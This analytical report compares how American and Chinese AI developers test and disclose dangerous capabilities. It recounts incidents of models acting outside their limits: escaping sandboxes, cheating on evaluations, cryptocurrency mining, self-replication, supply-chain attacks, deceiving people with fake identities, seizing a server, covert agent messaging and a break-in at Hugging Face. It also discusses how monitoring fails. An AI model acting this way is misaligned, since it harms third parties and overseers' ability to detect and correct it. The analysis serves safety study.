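Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again concluded that it had not crossed the threshold for research speed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi accepts the company's decision on CB-2 and tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment, but rejects the conclusion on research speed. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially by as much as 3. At 1.9 times the normal pace, a year of work yields 22.8 months of ordinary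 progress, compared with 24 months at the threshold. Because the estimate is so close to the threshold and its upper end is well above it, it cannot establish that the company is below the threshold.

Anthropic has a possible defence, because METR's estimate refers to an internal system, Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. Anthropic could be right about the model in the system card and still be at or past the threshold as a company, because its researchers use a different model. But thezvi says the two models are reasonably close in ability. Measurement will not easily settle such disputes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

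The evidence on novel weapons is more detailed. Anthropic had teams work with Mythos 5.2 on two exercises, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic attributes this kind of weakness partly to the model's poor judgement. For example, it cites research that is only superficially relevant and overrates the novelty of small variations. While thezvi agrees that the model probably falls short of the CB-2 threshold, he wants Anthropic to specify what score would have met it.

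The labels OpenAI and Anthropic give their models also reveal little on their own. Epoch AI's capability index puts GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, almost level. Yet OpenAI reports that its model has crossed a threshold for AI self-improvement, and Anthropic reports that its model has not. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives each researcher strong help, which is a much lower bar than Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace of progress. The companies could therefore publish opposite results even if they agreed entirely about what their models can do.

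### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind publishes its evaluation results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. It involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research, and harmful manipulation. At the time, Google described its approach to misalignment as exploratory, so its tests for misuse of Gemini were firmer than its tests for misalignment.

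Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three releases, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, within nine days that month. A report from November 2025 cannot establish how dangerous these models are, since METR recommends going no more than six months between evaluations.

xAI divides the subject differently. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, the company assesses malicious use and loss of control by measuring how the model behaves. It assesses what the model can do in three other areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation. For loss of control, then, xAI is measuring propensity, so even a good result would not show that Grok is too weak to cause harm.

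Meta's documentation has become more like its competitors'. Samadi cites Meta's Muse Spark and Claude 4 as examples of a recent phase in which developers describe thresholds, scorecards, external evaluations and release decisions much more explicitly.

### Z.ai, DeepSeek and the engineers

Z.ai has announced some of the most ambitious plans among Chinese developers. Its co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend the next two years on the "Touch High Project", which includes building AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for understanding how AI systems make decisions. The *Wall Street Journal* described the plan in a September article republished by Mint (2026).

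Tang evidently expects self-improving systems to need much stronger safety work, which does not fit the idea that Chinese developers are unaware of the risk. But his plan concerns future systems, so it does not show how dangerous Z.ai considers its current ones. The spending is also still a promise, and outsiders would need to know what results would make the company slow down or stop.

Z.ai made a bolder claim about its present abilities in August, when it announced that it had matched Anthropic's Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically. The Chinese government had pushed domestic companies to do so after Mythos was released. AISI dates Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability to April, so Z.ai's claim implied a lag of about four months. Epoch AI later put GLM-5.3's lag on cyber tasks at 6 to 7 months, so Z.ai may have overstated its progress. Either way, a developer that claims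 to match Mythos cannot easily argue that its models are too weak to be dangerous.

As recently as autumn 2025, the host of The Cognitive Revolution introduced *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Concordia AI head Brian Tse, by summarising Tse's view that the Chinese AI community cared less about self-improvement loops than about practical applications. Tang's plan suggests that this has changed, at least at one leading company. Outsiders may instead have missed some of the work. According to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Bloomberg column by Catherine Thorbecke, the researcher Zilan Qian has argued that many in the West do not realise how far along China is in self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

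DeepSeek has also given a warning. Thorbecke reports that a recent paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes the behaviour of AI agents as potentially "untrustworthy". The warning concerns propensity and falls well short of a threshold result, since an agent can be untrustworthy in small matters, such as misreporting its work, without being able to escape human control.

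Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, published a widely read personal essay in September. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months or a year. He keeps working on such systems because he believes other companies would build them anyway. His great fear is that a few companies will control the most advanced AI, and he especially distrusts Anthropic. He sees DeepSeek's open models as a partial remedy. DeepSeek has neither endorsed the essay nor asked him to remove it, but it shows that someone can take powerful AI very seriously and still regard an American lead as the danger.

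Other engineers at leading Chinese labs told the *Journal* that an existential threat looks remote because the technology is still so immature. The same article reports that researchers think they trail American labs "by months or more". These views are hard to reconcile with the American warnings, since a lag of months would put the danger only months away. The engineers' view makes sense if they think the Americans are exaggerating or that the real gap is much wider than the published estimates. Someone who has followed the American reports closely could hold either belief, so neither depends on Eric Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive the risk.

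Developers everywhere also have commercial reasons for what they disclose. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it issued its autumn warnings, and calling a model dangerous also advertises its power. But according to The Korea Times, Anthropic repeated its existential concerns in its prospectus, where they could put investors off. Still, companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, for fear of lawsuits, so the warning there is only modest evidence of what Anthropic believes. A Chinese developer, by contrast, could face restrictions if it admits that its model is dangerous and lose customers if it admits that the model is behind.

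### What Chinese developers publish

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) is the clearest early comparison of what developers disclose. It covers the published tests of seven developers, including DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). For biology and chemistry, it lists more than ten Anthropic evaluations of Claude 4 Opus, some of them compared against human performance, and a moderate level of detail from Google on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entry for DeepSeek's R1 is "None". All three models are now old, and "None" shows only that DeepSeek had published no such test.

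Zhipu had made a more specific promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when it joined American, European and other developers in committing to publish a safety framework, with thresholds for severe risks, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. It appears to have missed that date. The Cognitive Revolution describes the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 as China's first comprehensive one for severe risks from frontier models. If so, no Chinese company had produced an equivalent by February. In December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, also collected safety commitments from leading companies, but these were more general than the Seoul promise.

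China requires developers to test consumer AI products before release, so companies may have shown regulators results that they have not published. However, Chinese AI rules also cover political content and social stability, and a model can pass a test of its political content without anyone having checked whether it can break into a computer. Qian attributes the difference in disclosure to culture. She told the *Journal* that Chinese researchers do not have the same tradition of evaluating how their work affects society.

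Outside organisations have filled part of the gap. Tse said Concordia AI works directly with leading Chinese labs on safety frameworks and good practice. Its staff contributed to a technical report that evaluated more than 20 models in seven areas of risk, and its monitoring platform has tested whether DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous biological requests. Refusal tests reveal little about the danger from open-weight models, which depends on what a model can do after someone trains it to stop refusing.

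Outsiders depend more on a Chinese developer's own testing when its model is closed. According to TecAdmin, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November 2026, is available only through the company's service. Outsiders can query it but cannot fine-tune the weights to see what it does without its safeguards. Moonshot, by contrast, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and the best-known safety finding about Kimi K3 comes from an American company, Frontier Security, which reported that the model had exploited a loophole in a test sandbox.

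### Developers elsewhere

Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates also signed the Seoul commitments. They committed to a method for judging risk, but signing did not establish that their models are safe.

Mistral has a further obligation because it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety chapter requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model. They need to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. A European regulator may therefore know considerably more about a developer's results than the public does, as a Chinese regulator may.

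### The statements compared

The table separates results that developers obtained by testing against a threshold from other kinds of statement.

| Developer | Country | Own statement | Test behind it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, and High in biology and chemistry and in AI self-improvement | Tested and found over the line | AISI and Irregular on hacking; SecureBio and Sequitur Research on biology |
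| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 5.5 has CB-1 capabilities | Tested and treated as over the line | Not part of METR's evaluation |
| Anthropic | United States | Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities and has not brought a sustained doubling of research speed | Tested and found below the line | METR on AI research only, without verifying the threshold |
| Anthropic | United States | Catastrophic risk from misalignment is "low" | An argument from ability, propensity and safeguards | METR did not assess alignment |
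| Google | United States | Tests its models against thresholds and publishes the results | Threshold report on Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | At Google's discretion unless required |
| xAI | United States | Assesses Grok 4.20 for loss of control | Tests of behaviour, not of inability | Not established |
| Z.ai | China | Will pursue self-improving systems and "extreme safety governance" | None: a plan announced to staff | Not applicable |
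| Z.ai | China | Has matched Mythos at finding security flaws | Company announcement | Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 6–7 months behind on cyber tasks |
| DeepSeek | China | Agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy" | Research paper; no published biology or chemistry test for R1 as of July 2025 | Concordia AI on refusals of dangerous biological requests |
| Engineers at leading labs | China | An existential threat seems distant | None: said in interviews | None |

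## Have models behind the frontier already acted outside their limits?

Models behind the frontier have already acted outside the limits people set for them. The clearest cases are Moonshot's Kimi K3 and ROME, an agent that a team linked to Alibaba trained in 2025. Both count against the hazard claim because they show that a model can do something its operators never authorised without being the best in the world. But the most serious unauthorised acts of 2026 came from the strongest American models, which is some evidence that the danger grows with ability.

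### Kimi K3 and the open connection

On 6 August 2026, Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had left a test environment and reached the public internet. News reports disagreed about whose environment it was. A Reuters article, published in The Straits Times as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), placed the incident in a sandbox belonging to AISI, the British institute. Thorbecke's Bloomberg column attributed the finding to Frontier Security.

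*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frontier Security ran the test itself, in an environment it had built with Inspect, free testing software that AISI publishes. AISI called the company's account "inaccurate and irresponsible" and pointed out that whoever uses Inspect is responsible for configuring it. Headlines suggesting that Kimi K3 had escaped from the British government were therefore wrong.

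Frontier Security was testing how well Kimi K3 could defend computer systems. The company had not meant to give the model internet access, but the network settings left a connection open. Kimi K3 found that it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then downloaded the benchmark's official files and searched them for the answers.

"Escape" is a strong word for this, since the model broke no defence and attacked nobody. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) adds that the answers were freely available online, so Kimi K3 had no need to hack anything. The test therefore does not show what the model would have done if the answers had been behind a password.

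Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, thinks the episode suggests that Kimi K3 lacks the internal guardrails of its American rivals. That is a lot to infer from one incident. In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* had reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in hacking evaluations, and that searching the internet for solutions was a common method. The models AISI names in its results are all American. Kimi K3 behaved much as they do, and nobody has published how often it does this.

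Singer's point about availability is better supported. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the American models in that summer's incidents were either unreleased or running with safeguards that testers had deliberately lowered, whereas Kimi K3 was already public.

### ROME

ROME's case is more troubling, though the model is small by frontier standards. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced it, describes tools for training agents by reinforcement learning, including one that runs each practice task in a sandbox.

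During training, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's servers. The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, then traced the traffic to their own agent. It had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks didn't require them.

Mining cryptocurrency resembles an attempt to acquire resources, one of the abilities OpenAI associates with escape, but an agent that starts a mining program may have no plan for the proceeds, because agents in reinforcement learning try a great many actions. The researchers treated the behaviour as a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely. Even so, ROME used real computing power and a real outside connection, whereas Kimi K3 only cheated on a test.

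In this case, a Chinese team saw unauthorised behaviour in its own, fairly weak model and published a description of it almost nine months before Xu suggested that Chinese developers might not yet be able to perceive such risks.

### Tests of self-replication

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a December 2024 paper by Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that two open-weight models could replicate themselves. Both were weaker than the leading closed models of the time. In the tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate, running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90%. OpenAI and Google had both rated their own stronger models at the lowest level of risk for self-replication.

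The objection to the study is that its conditions made replication easy. The researchers told each model to replicate, gave it software for running commands, and ran it on a machine that already held its weights and had room for a second copy. Under those conditions, a model mostly had to copy files and start a program. The Fudan trials did not test any of the other steps that a model escaping from a company would have to take: getting its weights past the company's security, finding a computer powerful enough to run them, and keeping that computer without anyone noticing or cutting off payment.

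They do show that copying has not been the hard part since 2024. A developer who argues that its model cannot replicate must therefore base that claim on the other steps, and success at those depends as much on the security of the model's surroundings as on the model.

Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested self-replication as one of several risks. In a July 2025 technical report, it rated Chinese and Western models green if they fell below the yellow line in its own framework, yellow if they fell between the yellow and red lines, and red if they crossed the red line. No model was red for any risk. All were green for hacking and uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models were yellow. Most were yellow for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were yellow for biology and chemistry.

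By a Chinese standard, no model in mid-2025 warranted a halt, although some already warranted stronger safeguards. These results support the hazard claim for the models of that time, but not for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which came out a year or more later. The green rating for hacking is probably the most outdated.

### Kimi K3's hacking ability and safeguards

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, within a week of its release. Their preliminary assessment (CAISI, 2026) is the best evidence of how much damage a leading Chinese model could do, and it supports the hazard claim more than the headlines about an escape suggest.

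ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But on none of the 41 flaws did Kimi K3 achieve the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 on average.

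The testers also gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to attack. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 attempts |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts for the two most reliable |

One complete attack in ten attempts is too few for a reliable tool but enough to make the model a worrying hazard. If the true rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, someone who runs the model ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately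 built with a route to the goal.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American centre had reported a similar weakness in DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, which prompts a model to ignore its safety training, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider to divert them from the user's task.

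These findings mostly concern misuse, since a person has to ask for the attack or plant the instruction. The result on planted instructions is closer to loss of control because the agent stops following its user, but it is still obeying someone else. A weak model with weak safeguards is easy for others to direct. This is a different problem from a model acting on its own, and a developer could have either one without the other.

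### Do stronger models overstep more often?

In a test of GPT-6 Astra before its release, AISI gave OpenAI models a hacking task in a simulated environment and watched for supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. These attacks were outside the scope of the task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the still older GPT-5.5 in none.

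These figures combine propensity with ability, because a model has to attempt an attack and then succeed at it. If Astra and Sol had each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, and the whole difference would be due to skill. Astra does have a large advantage in skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test in which Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a hardened simulated network in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time.

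Skill is probably not the whole explanation. AISI found that Astra took other unsanctioned actions more often than the older models, including deceiving developers with fake identities and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

But Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks, so the 29.2% figure depends partly on how AISI set up the replies. AISI's main reservation is that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation and behaved differently because of it.

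In OpenAI's bait test, by contrast, Sol went after the bait in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for presenting Astra as far better behaved while leaving out the outside findings, which appear only in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI revised the card on 9 September to clarify how the bait test relates to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face break-in. It also added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

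Both results can be correct. If OpenAI trained Astra to avoid situations like the Hugging Face break-in, Astra would do well on a test modelled on that break-in but could still do badly on one about open-source software. Together, the tests show that changing the scenario can reverse the ranking of two models, so neither test can settle whether stronger models overstep more.

AISI's July incident seems at first to be stronger evidence because it happened on the live internet. AISI was running a hacking challenge that allowed internet access, with the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block misuse) switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the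 project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

The count of actions exaggerates the difference between the models because AISI did not divide its 122 runs of the challenge equally among the seven models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

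Mythos 5 overstepped about seven times as often per run as Sol. If the two models were equally inclined to overstep, there would be about a 2% chance of Sol accounting for at most one of the ten affected runs, but this calculation assumes that the runs were independent. They were not, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI says that the 19 actions arose mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. The table may therefore show one bad episode that spread, and a repeat of the exercise could give quite different results.

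The test itself also pushed the agents towards breaking the rules. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, since it had not thought this necessary, and it cannot say how far they understood that the people were real. In *Incident Report*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) describes the episode as the institute accidentally attacking others with the models' safety filters turned off. This description is fair but incomplete, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

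AISI's study of cheating is the best evidence on how often models break rules, because it compared several models on the same kind of task. AISI defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Across all the models it tested, AISI found that cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability. It thinks the details of each model's training, including training meant to make the model behave, have a large effect.

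AISI used another language model to detect the cheating, checked that model against examples people had found by hand, and calls the results lower bounds. If stronger models are better at hiding their cheating, the detector would miss more of it, and cheating could be rising even though the measured trend is flat. The study also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time.

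Safeguards cannot explain much of the difference between the American models, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters in both the July incident and the test of Astra. Safeguards matter more when comparing tests with ordinary use, because the public versions of these models run with filters on. Users of open-weight models can leave such filters out.

Most likely, training largely determines how often a model oversteps, and ability determines what it can accomplish when it does. If so, the hazard claim is right about the size of the harm but wrongly implies that weaker models are safe. Chinese models lag by 4 to 7 months in hacking, so the best ones in September 2026 were about as skilled as American models from between February and May. GPT-5.5, from late April, completed no supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation, and Chinese models of similar skill would probably have completed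 few or none. But the claim will be right about the harm only for a while, because their successors will soon be as skilled as Sol and Astra were.

That remains a guess until someone tests Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 in the same simulation with the same instructions. All the direct comparisons of unauthorised acts above are between American models, and a Chinese model as skilled as Sol but trained differently could overstep its limits more or less often.

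### Could people have stopped these models?

An unauthorised act amounts to a loss of control only if people cannot readily stop it. AISI easily stopped the agents in its July incident. Once its security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems, AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. The agents had explored their sandbox, but none tried to break out of it or to attack AISI itself.

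Noticing the behaviour was harder. It began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, and general security monitoring raised the alert only on 28 July. Even a weak model can do a fair amount in three days unobserved. ROME's developers likewise learned of its activity from a firewall. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

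To keep operating after people noticed, a model would have to move its weights to a computer its operators did not control, obtain enough computing power to run there, and stay hidden or defend itself. Weaker models have done parts of this in easy conditions. The Fudan models copied themselves on a machine that already held their weights, ROME opened an outside connection and diverted computing power, and Kimi K3 has once completed an attack on an undefended network. None of them is known to have combined these actions or to have resisted an attempt to shut it down.

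Even the strongest models have not shown that they could beat human defenders. The hardened network that the Astra models took over had automated protection but no security staff, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the result does not prove a model could evade a capable security team.

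Open weights change who has to stop a misbehaving model. AISI could end its July runs because the agents were running on its own machines. If a copy of Kimi K3 misbehaves on a stranger's computer, Moonshot cannot switch it off, and the person running it may not notice or care. Other people would then have to block its connections or persuade a hosting company to shut down the machine. They could probably stop today's Chinese models this way, but it would take longer than ending a test.

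## Does being ahead let a developer or a state see risks sooner?

A lead gives a developer more dangerous behaviour to observe, and to that extent being ahead does help it see risks sooner. But someone at the company still has to notice the behaviour, and in 2026 OpenAI took weeks or months to discover some of what its own agents had done. Governments depend on what developers tell them or let them test, so officials don't learn about risks just because their country is ahead.

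### What only a leading developer can see

In the article that Mint republished, Zilan Qian wrote that people at American labs "may see more dangerous things". The simplest reason is that a model has to be fairly capable before it can misbehave seriously. If an agent fails at the first obstacle in its sandbox, its developers can't see what it would have done had it got further.

Suppose a model always tries to do something unauthorised and must get past five obstacles to succeed. If it has a 50% chance at each one, it succeeds in about 3 runs out of 100 (0.5⁵). A model with an 80% chance at each succeeds in about 33 (0.8⁵). The stronger model's developer would almost certainly notice these successes, but the weaker model's developer might not see any, since there is a 53% chance of no success in 20 runs. AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks showed a similar pattern, with success rates of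 0% for GPT-5.5 and 29.2% for Astra.

However, the weaker model in this example makes an attempt in every run. A developer that records failed attempts as well as successes would see this propensity long before the model was skilled enough to succeed.

Leading developers also use models that nobody outside the company can use. The best evidence of what they learn from these models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval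 of 1.5 to 2.8.

The system card for a released model, Haiku 5.5, had put the figure at 1.7. METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The unreleased models rule out the idea that the pace was steady apart from one jump at Mythos, though someone who looked only at the public models could have argued this, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

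Even specialists were surprised. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. So people inside a leading company can know something important months before well-informed people outside it. But in this case they knew how fast the models were improving, which is different from having watched a model try to escape.

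Xu's emphasis on computing power also has some basis, because some behaviour appears only when many agents run at once. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, began leaving notes for one another on an internal server. By July they had developed rules for addressing messages, sharing tools and settling conflicts. METR later counted about 1,200 agents using this message board. A developer with only enough computing power to run a few dozen agents might never have seen such behaviour. OpenAI also needed a good deal of computing power to review millions of records of what its models had done.

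But the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face break-in was not unusually large. CyberScoop reports that it was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained it to persist and to work with other agents, and that only a few OpenAI staff used it. OpenAI saw this behaviour partly because of this training. A developer some months behind could train a model of that size in the same way and might well see the same behaviour.

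A lead can also make risks harder to see. Paul Christiano, who headed safety at the American government's AI centre from 2024 to 2026 and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that current training produces models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores. He says that when developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. OpenAI likewise found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. A weaker model may commit fewer dangerous acts, and its developer may detect them more easily.

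### How long the leading developers took to notice

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using the message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. In early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

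On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents had taken administrator control of the server on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the server unavailable. It then took the server offline, fixed the problems it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

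Hugging Face noticed the attack first, although it had no lead in AI. The agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and it cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. When its security team tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the models' safety filters hindered the work, The Record reports.

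Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to the 16th.) On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials it had found in the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI therefore needed the victim's help to recognise its own agents' work. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July and promised a full technical report (OpenAI, 2026).

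Other cases took longer. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had got into an Australian government portal in June. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest break-in was in April.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents exchange notes on an internal server | From mid-May | A team noticed around 26 May; the leaders of incident response were unaware in early July | About 2 weeks for the team, more than 7 for the leaders |
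| OpenAI agents take control of that server | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7–9 days |
| OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government portal | June | August | 1–3 months |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | Disclosed on 30 July | 3–4 months from the earliest tests to disclosure |

Anthropic may have noticed the behaviour some time before it told the public, so its figure is not strictly comparable with OpenAI's. The table also leaves out behaviour that nobody has noticed yet, at these companies or at Chinese ones. It shows that having the most capable models did not make American developers quick to find such behaviour, but not that they are slower than others.

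OpenAI's own records contained most of the evidence it needed to see the problem sooner. When it later read its models' chains of thought, it found that the models had written very openly about their attempts to deceive the evaluators. It also found that cheating had increased over the training runs leading up to the incident. The automatic review system that OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions, but the company was not using it in these tests. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

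Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If agents used such credentials to disable the sensors, their developer could take much longer to notice what they were doing.

Outsiders have not fully examined the missed warnings. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the team's observation in May and the alert in June.

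Anthropic and Meta each announced only in the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted them to search their records, or merely to publish what they already knew. If it prompted a search, even a leading developer found a risk in its own models because it had read about one in another developer's models.

### Who looks for risks in China

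Qian's other explanation is that Chinese researchers lack the American culture of evaluating how their work affects society, which is unrelated to how capable their models are. If she is right, building faster would not help Chinese developers see risks much sooner, because they could have stronger models and still not check them for risks.

An essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk attributes the shortage of AI safety work in China more to a lack of money than to attitudes. Its writer met many talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time, but the only paths open to them were an underfunded PhD track and a handful of jobs. According to the essay, independent safety work in China "has basically no money", largely because of two laws passed in 2016.

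The Charity Law puts charitable work under Communist Party leadership and encourages donors to support officially approved causes, such as education and health. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities supervise them. Many Chinese non-profits had received 80–90% of their money from abroad, but in the years after the Overseas NGO Law they came to receive 80–90% of it from within China.

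Chinese charities also receive much less money, about $21 billion in donations in 2023 compared with $557 billion in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250–600 million a year to AI safety, which is roughly 0.04–0.11% of the American total. If Chinese donors gave the same share, AI safety there would get $9–23 million a year. Companies supply 77% of Chinese donations, compared with 7% of American ones, so an independent Chinese evaluator might have to ask for money from the industry it was evaluating.

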